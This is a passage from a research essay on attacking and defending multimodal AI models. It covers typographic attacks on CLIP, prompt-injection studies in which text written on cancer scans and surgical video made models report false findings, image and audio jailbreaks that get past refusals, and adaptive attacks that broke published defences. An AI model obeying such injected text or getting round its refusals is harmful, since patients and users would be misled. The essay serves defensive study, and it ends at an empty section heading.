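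Goh and colleagues measured how often the attack succeeds by printing a word at eight fixed positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's output then named the object. Before the attack, it classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly. The word "trash" made it answer "waste container" in 95.4% of cases, and "shark" made it answer "great white shark" in 62.2%. "Meow" isn't the name of any class, but it produced "Siamese cat" in 46.5% of cases, so the attack works through associations as well as exact names. The words covered only about 8% of each image. But the researchers had searched for words that worked well, so an average word would probably have done worse.

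*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* compares this to the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and make more mistakes when naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. CLIP can't spend longer on harder cases, and it made errors at a very high rate on the same test.

### Does the weakness come with the ability to read?

Some people conclude that no training can make a model safe from attacks written in images without removing its ability to read them, because a model that reads receipts and screenshots must let written words affect its output.

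The premise is correct, but the conclusion needs more than that words have some effect. A person who sees an apple with a note saying "iPod" can read the note and still say that it is an apple. CLIP fails because it has only one vector for the whole picture. Suppose the picture shows object A with the name of object B written on it. In a simplified model, the image vector is

$$v = a\,u_A + b\,u_B$$

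where u_A and u_B are the vectors of the two captions, each of length 1, and a and b are the contributions of the object and the written word. If c is the cosine similarity of the two captions, the image's similarity to caption A exceeds its similarity to caption B by

$$v\cdot u_A - v\cdot u_B = (a-b)(1-c)$$

This is negative whenever b is larger than a, meaning that CLIP chooses the label for the written word when the word contributes more than the object. If this model were accurate, the intractability argument would hold for CLIP. The written word "iPod" and a pictured iPod would move the vector in the same direction, so no caption could separate them, and the only remedy would be to make b smaller, which would make CLIP worse at reading.

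The real vectors contain more information than this. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote a wrong class name on each picture from 100 ImageNet classes. They trained a simple classifier to identify the written word from CLIP's internal summary of the picture. At the last layer, the classifier was right more than 99% of the time in every model they tested. Since it could tell the written word from the pictured object, written and pictured concepts must leave different traces in the summary.

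Defense-Prefix, a defence that Azuma and Matsui published in 2023, uses this difference by adding a learned token to the captions and leaving the image encoder unchanged. Liu, Ye and colleagues tested it on five CLIP models in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026). On a set of photographs with misleading sticky notes, it raised average accuracy from 45.6% to 67.8%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 0.1 percentage points. Because the image encoder is unchanged, it can still read as well as before, so at least part of this weakness can be removed without reducing the ability to read.

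The remaining vulnerability is harder to remove because written words are sometimes the best evidence about an object. A photograph can't show whether a plain white bottle contains bleach or milk, so a model should rely on the label. If somebody has swapped the labels, both the model and a person will be wrong. No defence that works from the picture alone can prevent this deception.

### Switching off the components that read

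Other defences work inside the image encoder. A transformer encoder uses small components called attention heads to move information between image patches. Each head computes how much information to take from each patch. In CLIP's encoder, the heads also move information from the patches into a summary token, from which the encoder computes the image's vector in the shared space.

To find attention heads that specialise in reading, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention went to the patches with text. They then switched heads off one at a time, starting with those that gave text the largest share, and kept a head off only if accuracy on attacked images improved. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a full percentage point. Switching off between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads raised accuracy on pictures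 with a wrong class name written on them by 17 to 22 points, to between 67% and 79%.

They also tested a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. On one of four test sets, misleading text reduced accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. With the reading heads turned off, accuracy under attack was 81.4%.

The defense makes models worse at reading. Hufe and colleagues asked the models to pick the word in a picture from a list. With a short list, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% and the largest model's from 74.8% to 54.5%. Across all models and lists, accuracy fell by 8 to 30 percentage points. Most reports of a negligible loss rely on object-naming tests, which rarely require reading. Hufe and colleagues recommend their models only where the risk of manipulation outweighs the usefulness of reading.

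Liu and colleagues found the reading heads without labelled images. They broke each head's output into features and checked which pictures activated each feature most. The pictures that activate a feature for cats look alike, while those that activate a feature for lettering, such as watermarks, posters and product labels, have little in common besides text. They identified the reading heads as those dominated by features with such varied pictures. A second version of the method traces each feature back to the image patches that activate it and checks whether they contain text. The table shows the percentage of objects named correctly, averaged over five CLIP models.

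| Defence | Ordinary pictures | 1,000 sticky-note attacks | 180 sticky-note attacks | Pictures edited to include text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 71.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, by similarity of pictures | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 75.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, by location of text | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
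| Liu and colleagues, by similarity, only when triggered | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 74.8 |

The choice of heads matters. When Liu and colleagues instead switched off the same number of heads at random, 20 times for each model, the average gain never exceeded 7.9 points, and three of the five models became worse on average. Random choices also did much more damage on ordinary pictures.

The last row of the table is a version that switches a head off only when its output is unusually strong. If φ is the strength of the head's contribution to the summary token for a given picture, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of φ on pictures without text, the head goes off when

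$$\frac{\varphi-\mu}{\sigma} > \theta$$

where θ is a threshold chosen for each model. On the largest model, this reduced the loss on ordinary pictures from about 3 points to 0.4. It does little to preserve reading, because the heads go off precisely when text appears. Liu and colleagues also found that scrambled letters singled out nearly the same heads as real words did. The heads evidently respond to the look of writing, so this method can't distinguish a malicious label from a useful one.

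A much simpler defence did better than Dyslexify. Hufe and colleagues used a separate program to find and blur the text in each picture before CLIP processed it. Accuracy under attack was 69% to 81%, higher than Dyslexify's on all five models, and accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by at most about 0.3 points. The blurring has to run on every image, and CLIP can no longer read any text the program finds. A product could still recognise objects and read text by identifying objects from the blurred copy and passing the words to a separate text reader, but it would need a rule for which result to use when they conflict.

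*Less is More* (2023) intervenes even earlier, by filtering or blurring text in the images used to train CLIP. The paper also introduced a demanding test in which the word written on each picture is the name of the class most easily confused with the correct one.

It is unclear how much any of this helps a complete vision-language model. Dyslexify stops the reading heads from writing to the summary token, but LLaVA uses the patch vectors, which still carry the text. Liu and colleagues found features specialised for lettering in the image encoders of Qwen, InternVL and Gemma models, but this doesn't show that a model could work without them.

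Hufe and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the defence. They consider such a test infeasible because there is no gradient to follow when choosing written words. I don't find this convincing, since an attacker can try many words, fonts, sizes and positions and keep what works. Goh and colleagues found several of their attack words by this kind of brute-force search. I would therefore read the figures for all these defences as results against an attacker who hasn't adapted to them.

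### Instructions printed on medical images

In a complete vision-language model, words in a picture can also act as commands. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* with images of 18 confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue slides and skin photographs. The user asked the model to describe the image, and the injected text told it to name the organ but report that it looked healthy.

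The researchers placed this text in the written prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it. In the images, they used large high-contrast letters, low-contrast letters or a tiny font. They ran 594 attacks in all on four models that could recognise the organ at least half the time. They excluded Gemini 1.5 because its safeguards blocked radiology images.

| Model | Cancers missed without attack | Cancers missed with injected text | Attack success rate |
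|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The attack success rate is roughly the difference between the other two columns, because a model that would have missed the cancer anyway doesn't count as deceived. The first column shows that none of these general-purpose models diagnosed reliably even without an attack. With only 18 images, the differences between models are uncertain, but the overall effect is too large to be due to chance.

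Making the text hard for people to see didn't weaken the attack much on GPT-4o or Reka Core, but low contrast weakened it considerably on the two Claude models. This may be because the Claude models could no longer read the text, in which case being better at reading low-contrast text would have made them more vulnerable.

Text typed into the prompt was about as harmful as text in the image. These models might therefore nearly meet the modest standard for a fix, but only because they already resisted injected text so poorly.

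Clusmann and colleagues tried telling the model to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first answer and look for malicious content, and combining the two. None of these protected Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 64.8% to 27.8%. The researchers consider the problem "not easily fixable" because the model is only following instructions, but they see the Claude 3.5 Sonnet result as a promising sign that further training could help.

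### Reading an instruction without following it

Models follow instructions because developers train them to, so developers could in principle also train them to report words in an image rather than follow them. If asked to describe a scan with an instruction written on it, such a model would mention the instruction and then describe the tumour. Unlike switching off the reading heads, this would preserve the model's ability to read.

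A blanket rule against following words in images would be too strict. A student who photographs a worksheet and asks for help with question three wants the model to follow the worksheet's wording. The model has to determine whether the user wants it to follow the text, and the picture alone doesn't contain that information. The same is true of web pages and emails, which is why prompt injection is also a problem for browsing and coding agents.

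Comparing results across model generations gives some indirect evidence about what better training can achieve. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 video clips of operations and endoscopies, with tasks such as finding a needle or noticing bleeding. The attacker placed misleading text in the prompt or overlaid it on the video. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

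| Model | No attack | Text in the prompt | Text briefly at the start of the video | Text throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74 | 26 | 61 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 45 | 71 | 50 |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65 | 21 | 44 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70 | 21 | 39 | 16 |

With text throughout the video, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 52 points and its successor lost 30. The newer model was also more accurate without an attack, and its answers sometimes included a warning that the overlay didn't match the video. Resistance and ability can therefore improve together, contrary to a simple version of the intractability argument. But an assistant that is right half the time under attack isn't fit for an operating theatre, and the comparison doesn't show which change in training made the newer model more resistant. The developers have since released newer models, so the figures are better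 evidence of the type of problem than of its present size.

The bleeding test shows why teaching a model to ignore commands wouldn't be enough. The overlay contained a false statement rather than a command. In clips with bleeding, it said that none had been detected, and in clips without bleeding, it said that there was some. On clips without bleeding, the false statement reduced Qwen's accuracy from 70% to 3%. An overlay made to look like ordinary information from the device reduced GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy on clips with bleeding from 80% to 50%, as much as a conspicuous one did. A model trained to follow only its user's commands could still rely on such a statement, and real surgical displays contain text that the model should rely on.

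Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to judge the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. Under attack, the models made mistakes in these judgements too. The researchers conclude that the text disrupts perception and doesn't just override the final answer. That is plausible, but a model might also fit its written reasoning to a conclusion it has already taken from the overlaid text. Spelling out the steps made GPT-o4-mini-high more vulnerable (its accuracy fell from 50% to 37%) and Qwen less vulnerable (its accuracy rose from 42% to 67%). The test included only ten clips of bleeding, so neither change is firm evidence for or against step-by-step reasoning as a defence.

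### Refusals that don't carry over from typed text

When the user is the attacker, the words in the image already have the user's authority, so teaching the model whose instructions to follow doesn't help. The model has to recognise in an image the same forbidden requests it would refuse in typed text.

For *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and Birur (2025) sent seven frontier models 1,900 prompts in image and audio form. The prompts covered generally harmful content, child sexual exploitation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some models that refused almost every typed request complied with more than 75% of the requests in altered form. The highest rate was 89%, for versions of Llama 4. In the audio tests, different companies' models had different weaknesses, and simply converting technical requests to speech succeeded 25% of the time.

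The image attacks in *Beyond Text* also broke up or disguised the key words of a request, so some of their success may come from the disguise rather than the picture. Measuring how well refusals carry over to images would require comparing each disguised picture with typed text disguised in the same way. The plain speech test comes closer to isolating the effect of switching from text to another input. If the models refused nearly all of the typed versions, about three-quarters of those refusals carried over to speech. Safety training on text evidently has some effect on speech but leaves a substantial gap.

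The way these models are trained may explain why refusals learned from text partly carry over to images and sound. The projector's training teaches the language model to interpret images, and similar training does the same for sound, so a spoken request may produce internal vectors similar to those of a typed one. Where the vectors are similar enough, the model still refuses. But the training rewards correct descriptions and answers, and nothing in it ensures that a request in an image or recording produces every feature that would trigger a refusal in text.

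A developer could avoid the problem for plain speech and legible text by transcribing them and running the usual safety checks on the transcript. This wouldn't protect against prompt injection, because transcription preserves the malicious instruction. It would also miss requests that depend on the picture and the words together, such as a photograph of a dangerous device with a question about "this".

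### A gap in coverage, or an endless supply of encodings?

The optimistic interpretation is that models fail on image and audio requests because developers wrote most of their safety examples as text. Developers would need to add harmful requests in image and audio form, each with a refusal, along with harmless requests in the same form so that the model doesn't start refusing every picture of text. The differences between companies support this view, because a weakness inherent in accepting sound would probably cause similar failures in every company's models. However, those models may differ in other ways too.

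Pessimists reply that safety examples will never cover every form a harmful request can take. An attacker needs only one form that the model understands but does not reliably refuse. More safety examples increase the number of forms it reliably refuses, but each improvement in reading handwriting, following accents or interpreting diagrams increases the number it understands. Disguises can also be combined. Twenty independent disguises, each used or not, give 2²⁰ combinations, about a million. Many of these would be unintelligible to the model and therefore useless to an attacker, but a more capable model would understand more of them.

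Both sides can accept this description, but they disagree about whether R can grow only example by example. To give a useful answer, a model must have recovered the meaning of the request, however the user encoded it. If the refusal depended on this meaning, R would include everything in D, and new encodings wouldn't matter. Kumar and colleagues conclude that safety will require this sort of reasoning about meaning. But a model may work out the meaning only gradually, while it is writing its answer. The model would then also have to be able to refuse partway through, or another check would have to examine the answer before the user receives it.

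An experiment could help decide between these views. Researchers would train one copy of a model on safety examples in text only, and a second copy on the same examples plus others in several image and audio forms. They would then test both on forms that neither had encountered. If the second copy refused many more harmful requests than the first, without refusing more harmless ones, it would have learned something about what requests mean. If it improved only on the forms it was trained on, developers would have to keep adding examples as attackers found new encodings.

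I expect the optimistic view to be closer to right for plain speech and legible text, because a model that understands them well has most of what it needs to refuse harmful requests. I expect some elaborate disguises to keep working. People can disguise typed requests too, so a realistic goal for developers is to make image and audio attacks succeed no more often than equally elaborate text attacks.

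## The record of defences for image classifiers and language models

Researchers have been defending image classifiers against adversarial examples for more than a decade, and their record gives some idea of what to expect for multimodal models. One defence, adversarial training, has improved slowly and survived repeated attempts to break it. Many alternatives failed soon after publication, and defences for language models have done no better than those alternatives.

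### Robust accuracy since 2017

Robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has altered each one within a fixed budget. The usual test allows a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs that are 32 pixels wide and fall into ten classes, such as horses and ships. ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, and its usual budget is 4/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four white-box and black-box attacks.

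In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network throughout training and adjusts its weights θ to lower the loss on the attacked images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem as Mądry and colleagues defined it, and the outer part averages over the training images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so developers approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten steps of 2/255 per image, which makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation as usual.

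The table below combines several sources. The AutoAttack result for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues comes from *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023). For that network's accuracy on unaltered images, the table uses the average for 2018 leaderboard entries from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The entry by Peng and colleagues comes from a copy of the leaderboard in Carlini's *Initial Query*. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set the current leaderboard records. For ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) re-tested a 2020 network by Salman and colleagues on 1,000 images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported a higher ImageNet figure than the leaderboard's best.

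| Test and budget | Year | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | about 87% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2023 | Peng and colleagues | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2024 | Amini and colleagues | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 2020 | Salman and colleagues | 70.5% | 40.0% |
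| ImageNet, 4/255 | 2024 | Amini and colleagues | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 2024 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the error rate under attack fell from 56% to 25% in seven years, and accuracy on unaltered images also rose. In July 2026, Bunzel still found the two records by Amini and colleagues at the top of the leaderboard and no entry newer than 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have stopped submitting results. The leaderboard is certainly incomplete. Its ImageNet entries reach at most 81.48% accuracy on unaltered images, so it doesn't include the network by Wang and colleagues, which reached 83.9%.

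Data made a large difference to that network. Wang and colleagues trained it on DataComp-1B, a web-scale collection of images, using 5.12 billion samples only 84 pixels wide, then 38.4 million at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336. The result beat the previous record by 11.4 percentage points, far more than any other recent step. Training methods have improved too. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* lists two networks of the same design and size (87.8 million parameters). The 2022 network had a robust accuracy of 38.8%, and the 2024 network had 53.1%.

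The latest CIFAR-10 record needs more caution than the one before it. Amini and colleagues took the finished network of Bartoldson and colleagues and added a filter before each activation function, the step that makes a layer's output non-linear. If a feature's value lies close to its average, the filter replaces it with the average:

$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

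Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the training images, and α sets the width of the filter. Small deviations from the mean carry little information about the picture, but an attacker can use them. The filter also makes the gradient zero near the mean, so some of the 1.6-point gain could come from gradient-based attacks failing to find adversarial images that exist, rather than from real robustness. AutoAttack includes a black-box attack that doesn't need gradients, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

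All these figures apply to attacks that can change each pixel value only by a limited amount. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) noted in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that training against such changes gives only limited protection when the attacker's limit takes another form. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a test by Dai and colleagues of 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case across all of these, the models did worse than random guessing.

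Robust models have also been less accurate, as expected from the proved trade-off. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinarily trained model of the same design where he could find one. On average, the robust models were 7.9 points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered ImageNet pictures. The loss is larger on CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The most robust CIFAR-100 network gets 75.13% of unaltered pictures right and 44.78% of attacked ones. A vision-language model can give far more than 100 different answers, so the CIFAR-10 figures probably make the multimodal problem look easier than it is.

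### What further gains would cost

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 to find out how much more computing power could achieve. They varied the size of the network, the number of attack steps, the loss function and the amount of synthetic data, meaning artificial pictures made by an image generator. For the best network at each level of compute, they fitted

$$\text{robust accuracy} = C\cdot(\text{compute})^{0.01}$$

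With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which takes a network from 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 75% would take (75/60)^100, or about five billion, times as much compute. The exponent is rounded, so the true factor could be a few million or far more than five billion, but no developer could afford even a few million times as much.

This estimate was too pessimistic, because Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% the next year without any such increase. Their main advantage was using 300 million synthetic pictures, while Debenedetti and colleagues had used at most one million. The earlier study had found that robustness grew faster with compute when extra data was available. It also found published results hard to repeat. With a setup that had reportedly reached 63.58%, the researchers got 59.92%, even after carefully checking their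 code and settings.

Bartoldson and colleagues included the amount and quality of data in their own formula. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on synthetic pictures from seven generators of different quality. For perfect synthetic data, the loss under attack follows

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training pictures, and E the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. The other letters are constants fitted to the results.

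The formula showed that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too little data. With the same compute as the earlier record, a network less than a third of the size, trained on more pictures, raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. But the formula predicts a ceiling near 90%. Reaching it would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs then in use for training AI models. That is hundreds of millions of times the compute used for the 73.71% network. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that large further gains will need better algorithms and network designs.

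### How people do on the same images

The 90% ceiling could mean either that the formula is wrong or that the test is impossible to pass. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their own team the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 pictures (out of 10,000) that their best network got wrong. On average, the three named about 64% of them correctly. Assuming that they would also have named every picture the network got right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling. GPT-4, tested the same way, would have reached 85.31%.

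The researchers classed 727 of the 2,629 attacked pictures as invalid because neither people nor GPT-4 could reliably find the labelled object in them. In about 39% of these, the attack had changed the picture so that most people identified the same wrong object as the network did. A budget of 8/255 is enough to do this to a picture 32 pixels wide, at least when the attacker optimises against a robust network. When the invalid pictures are excluded, robust accuracy is 79.49% for the network and 96.46% for people.

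This makes the remaining gap smaller than it appears, since a classifier shouldn't still label a picture a horse once the picture looks like something else. It doesn't establish how robust people are, because the three viewers were members of the research team and, as in the earlier experiment on briefly shown images, faced only transferred attacks.

### Defences that only blocked the test attack

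Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so many researchers have looked for defences that need less. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, all presented as able to withstand white-box attacks. They found that seven relied on "obfuscated gradients", which made it hard for the test attack to find adversarial examples but did not remove them.

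Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the picture reaches the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to choose a direction. But the classifier itself is as fragile as before, and raising every brightness value by 8 still moves about half of them to the next multiple.

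Athalye and colleagues got round such defences by replacing the useless gradient with an approximate one. If g is the rounding and f the classifier, then g(x) is close to x, and the attacker can act as if the rounding did nothing when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps still leads to an adversarial example. Other defences made random choices each time they processed a picture, and the researchers attacked these by averaging the gradient over many runs. A third group of defences ran the picture through so many stages of computation that the gradient grew or shrank until it was useless, and the researchers rewrote the problem to avoid this.

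They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, reducing the accuracy of five to 5% or less. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, and it still keeps 44% under AutoAttack, a later attack by other researchers. This is good evidence that its robustness is real.

Athalye and colleagues list signs that a defence is only hiding its gradients. A one-step attack may do better than an iterative one, or a black-box attack better than a white-box one, though in both cases the attacker with more options should do at least as well. Another sign is that an attack fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image, since it should then be able to succeed by replacing the whole image.

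Sometimes the attack used to test a defence was too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tested a defence that combined several small networks. Its developers had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a budget of about 2.6 brightness steps. The table shows how the accuracy fell as the researchers improved the attack.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
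| As the defence's developers reported | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A second method, starting from pictures the networks already got wrong | 5% |
| The second method repeated on the remaining pictures | 0% |

The first five rows all use PGD, the attack that developers of defences most often run themselves. Better settings and longer runs were enough to remove nearly all the reported robustness.

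A more recent case shows that a standard set of attacks can't replace an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence. The "ensemble everything everywhere" defence randomly transforms a picture at several resolutions and combines the outputs of the network's inner layers. Its developers claimed a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10, close to the record, and 48% on CIFAR-100, above the record, without adversarial training. They had tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and the altered pictures looked meaningful to people, which researchers associate with real robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) used an adaptive attack to reduce accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%, and to 14% on CIFAR-100.

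A measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, which a better attack can lower. RobustBench restricts which models it accepts to try to keep out defences that only block gradients, but its figures could still fall.

### Twelve defences for language models

The same has happened with defences for language models. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and several other organisations. Developers had usually tested these defences on fixed lists of known attack texts, or with automated searches that used little computing power and were not adapted to the defence.

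Nasr and colleagues spent considerable resources on their attacks and adapted them to each of the 12 defences. They used gradient descent, reinforcement learning, random search and human-guided exploration. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

These rates aren't directly comparable with the robust accuracy of image classifiers, because attackers of language models had no limit equivalent to a perturbation budget. Attackers with less time and money would also succeed less often. But the results show that a success rate near zero is weak evidence that a defence works if the attacks weren't adaptive, and the same caution applies to defences for multimodal models.

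It is unclear whether larger language models will be easier to defend. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites studies that support either answer and notes that attackers succeed more often when they have more compute. A test that gives the attacker a fixed amount of compute therefore has limited value. Another possible defence is to let the model do more computation before it answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which tested mostly small vision-language models, found that this can considerably increase robustness if training has prepared the model to apply security rules to attacked inputs. It also cites research in which longer reasoning increased the risk, for instance when the attacker could read the reasoning.

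### Why the newer problems are harder

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the field moved on to language models before solving its simplest problem, robustness to small pixel changes. They point out that this problem remains open after a decade of research, even though the attacker's goal, the allowed changes and the measure of success were all clear. They warn that another decade of work "may fail to produce meaningful progress".

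In their view, the problems are harder to define because nobody can say exactly which outputs count as harmful or which inputs count as attacks. If a user asks a model to repeat a harmful text they supplied, the output is harmful but reveals no new weakness. The problems are also harder to solve because text is discrete, which makes it difficult to search for attacks using gradients, and people still find better attacks than automated searches do. Developers therefore can't generate the strongest attacks automatically during training, as they do in adversarial training for images.

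Evaluation is also harder. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but the judge makes mistakes, and the same attack can fool it. Rando and colleagues give the extreme example of a defence that uses the same judge as a filter and blocks every answer it labels unsafe. That defence would get a perfect score from the judge. Companies also update closed models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to reproduce a result.

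Multimodal models present both the easier problem of defending image classifiers and the harder one of defending language models. Developers can search automatically for strong attacks that use optimised noise and train the model against them, as they do with classifiers. But the model can write anything, so somebody still has to judge its output. Attacks that use printed instructions, or that move a request from text into another type of input, are as poorly defined as text attacks.

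Rando and colleagues also report opposing views. Some researchers think the field is messy because it is finally studying real security problems instead of toy ones. Others think preventing jailbreaks could be easier than classifying attacked images, since a model only has to avoid certain behaviour in every context, whereas a classifier must give every label in the right context. A third view is that several imperfect defences together could make attacks acceptably rare. The second view is somewhat convincing for the most dangerous requests, where refusing is always right, but less so for prompt injection, where the same action can be correct or disastrous depending on who asked for it.

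### Certificates from randomised smoothing

A certificate is a proof that covers every attack within a set limit, so an adaptive attack within that limit can't overturn it. *Auto-ART* credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing randomised smoothing, which provides certificates for input changes measured by straight-line (L2) distance.

The method turns an existing classifier f into a new one. To label a picture, the new classifier makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise for each brightness value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability for the second most common. No change to the picture shorter than

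$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the new classifier's label. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the picture. If an attacker changes the picture by δ, the whole cloud moves by δ. When this move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that f must give mostly the same labels in both. In the worst case for the defender, the boundaries between labels are flat and perpendicular to δ. The probability of label A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), and that of label B rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The two become equal when ‖δ‖ reaches R.

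Take σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, with brightness scaled to run from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

$$R=\frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28+1.28)\approx 0.64$$

An attack of length 0.3 could reduce the probability of label A from 90% to about 75% at worst, and one of length 0.64 could reduce it to 50%.

The protection this gives depends on how the attacker spreads the change. The certificate covers a change of up to 163 brightness steps to a single value. But a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a change spread evenly over all of them is √150,528, or 388, times as long as the change to each one. The certificate therefore covers an even change of only 0.64/388 = 0.00165 per value, or about 0.4 of a brightness step. The common budget of 8/255, used in full on every value, has a length of 12.2, or 19 times the certified radius.

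Neither way of increasing the radius is enough to close this gap. With the same probabilities, certifying a length of 12.2 would require a σ of about 9.5, which is more than nine times the whole brightness range and would leave nothing of the picture visible. Even σ = 0.5, about 128 brightness steps, is very heavy noise.

Raising p_A helps only a little, because the developer must estimate it from a limited number of copies. Even if f gave label A to all 100,000 copies, the developer could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.99993. That bound certifies a radius of about 1.9, or 1.25 brightness steps if the change is spread evenly across the image.

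### Certificates for CLIP and vision-language models

CLIP is a classifier when it chooses among a fixed list of captions, so the theorem applies to it directly. The certificate holds only for that list, and the radius is useful only if CLIP can recognise very noisy photographs.

Certifying a complete vision-language model is harder than certifying its encoder alone, because the method needs a small set of labels to count and the model writes free text. As with the sphere theorem, one could count acceptable and unacceptable answers to a fixed question. If 90% of the answers to noisy copies were acceptable and σ were 0.5, the theorem would guarantee that most answers stayed acceptable for any image change shorter than 0.64. Near that limit, however, almost half of the answers could be unacceptable. A product would therefore have to run the model many times for each image, judge each answer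 reliably, and discard the minority. The certificate would apply only to the question that was tested.

### Steady progress or an open problem?

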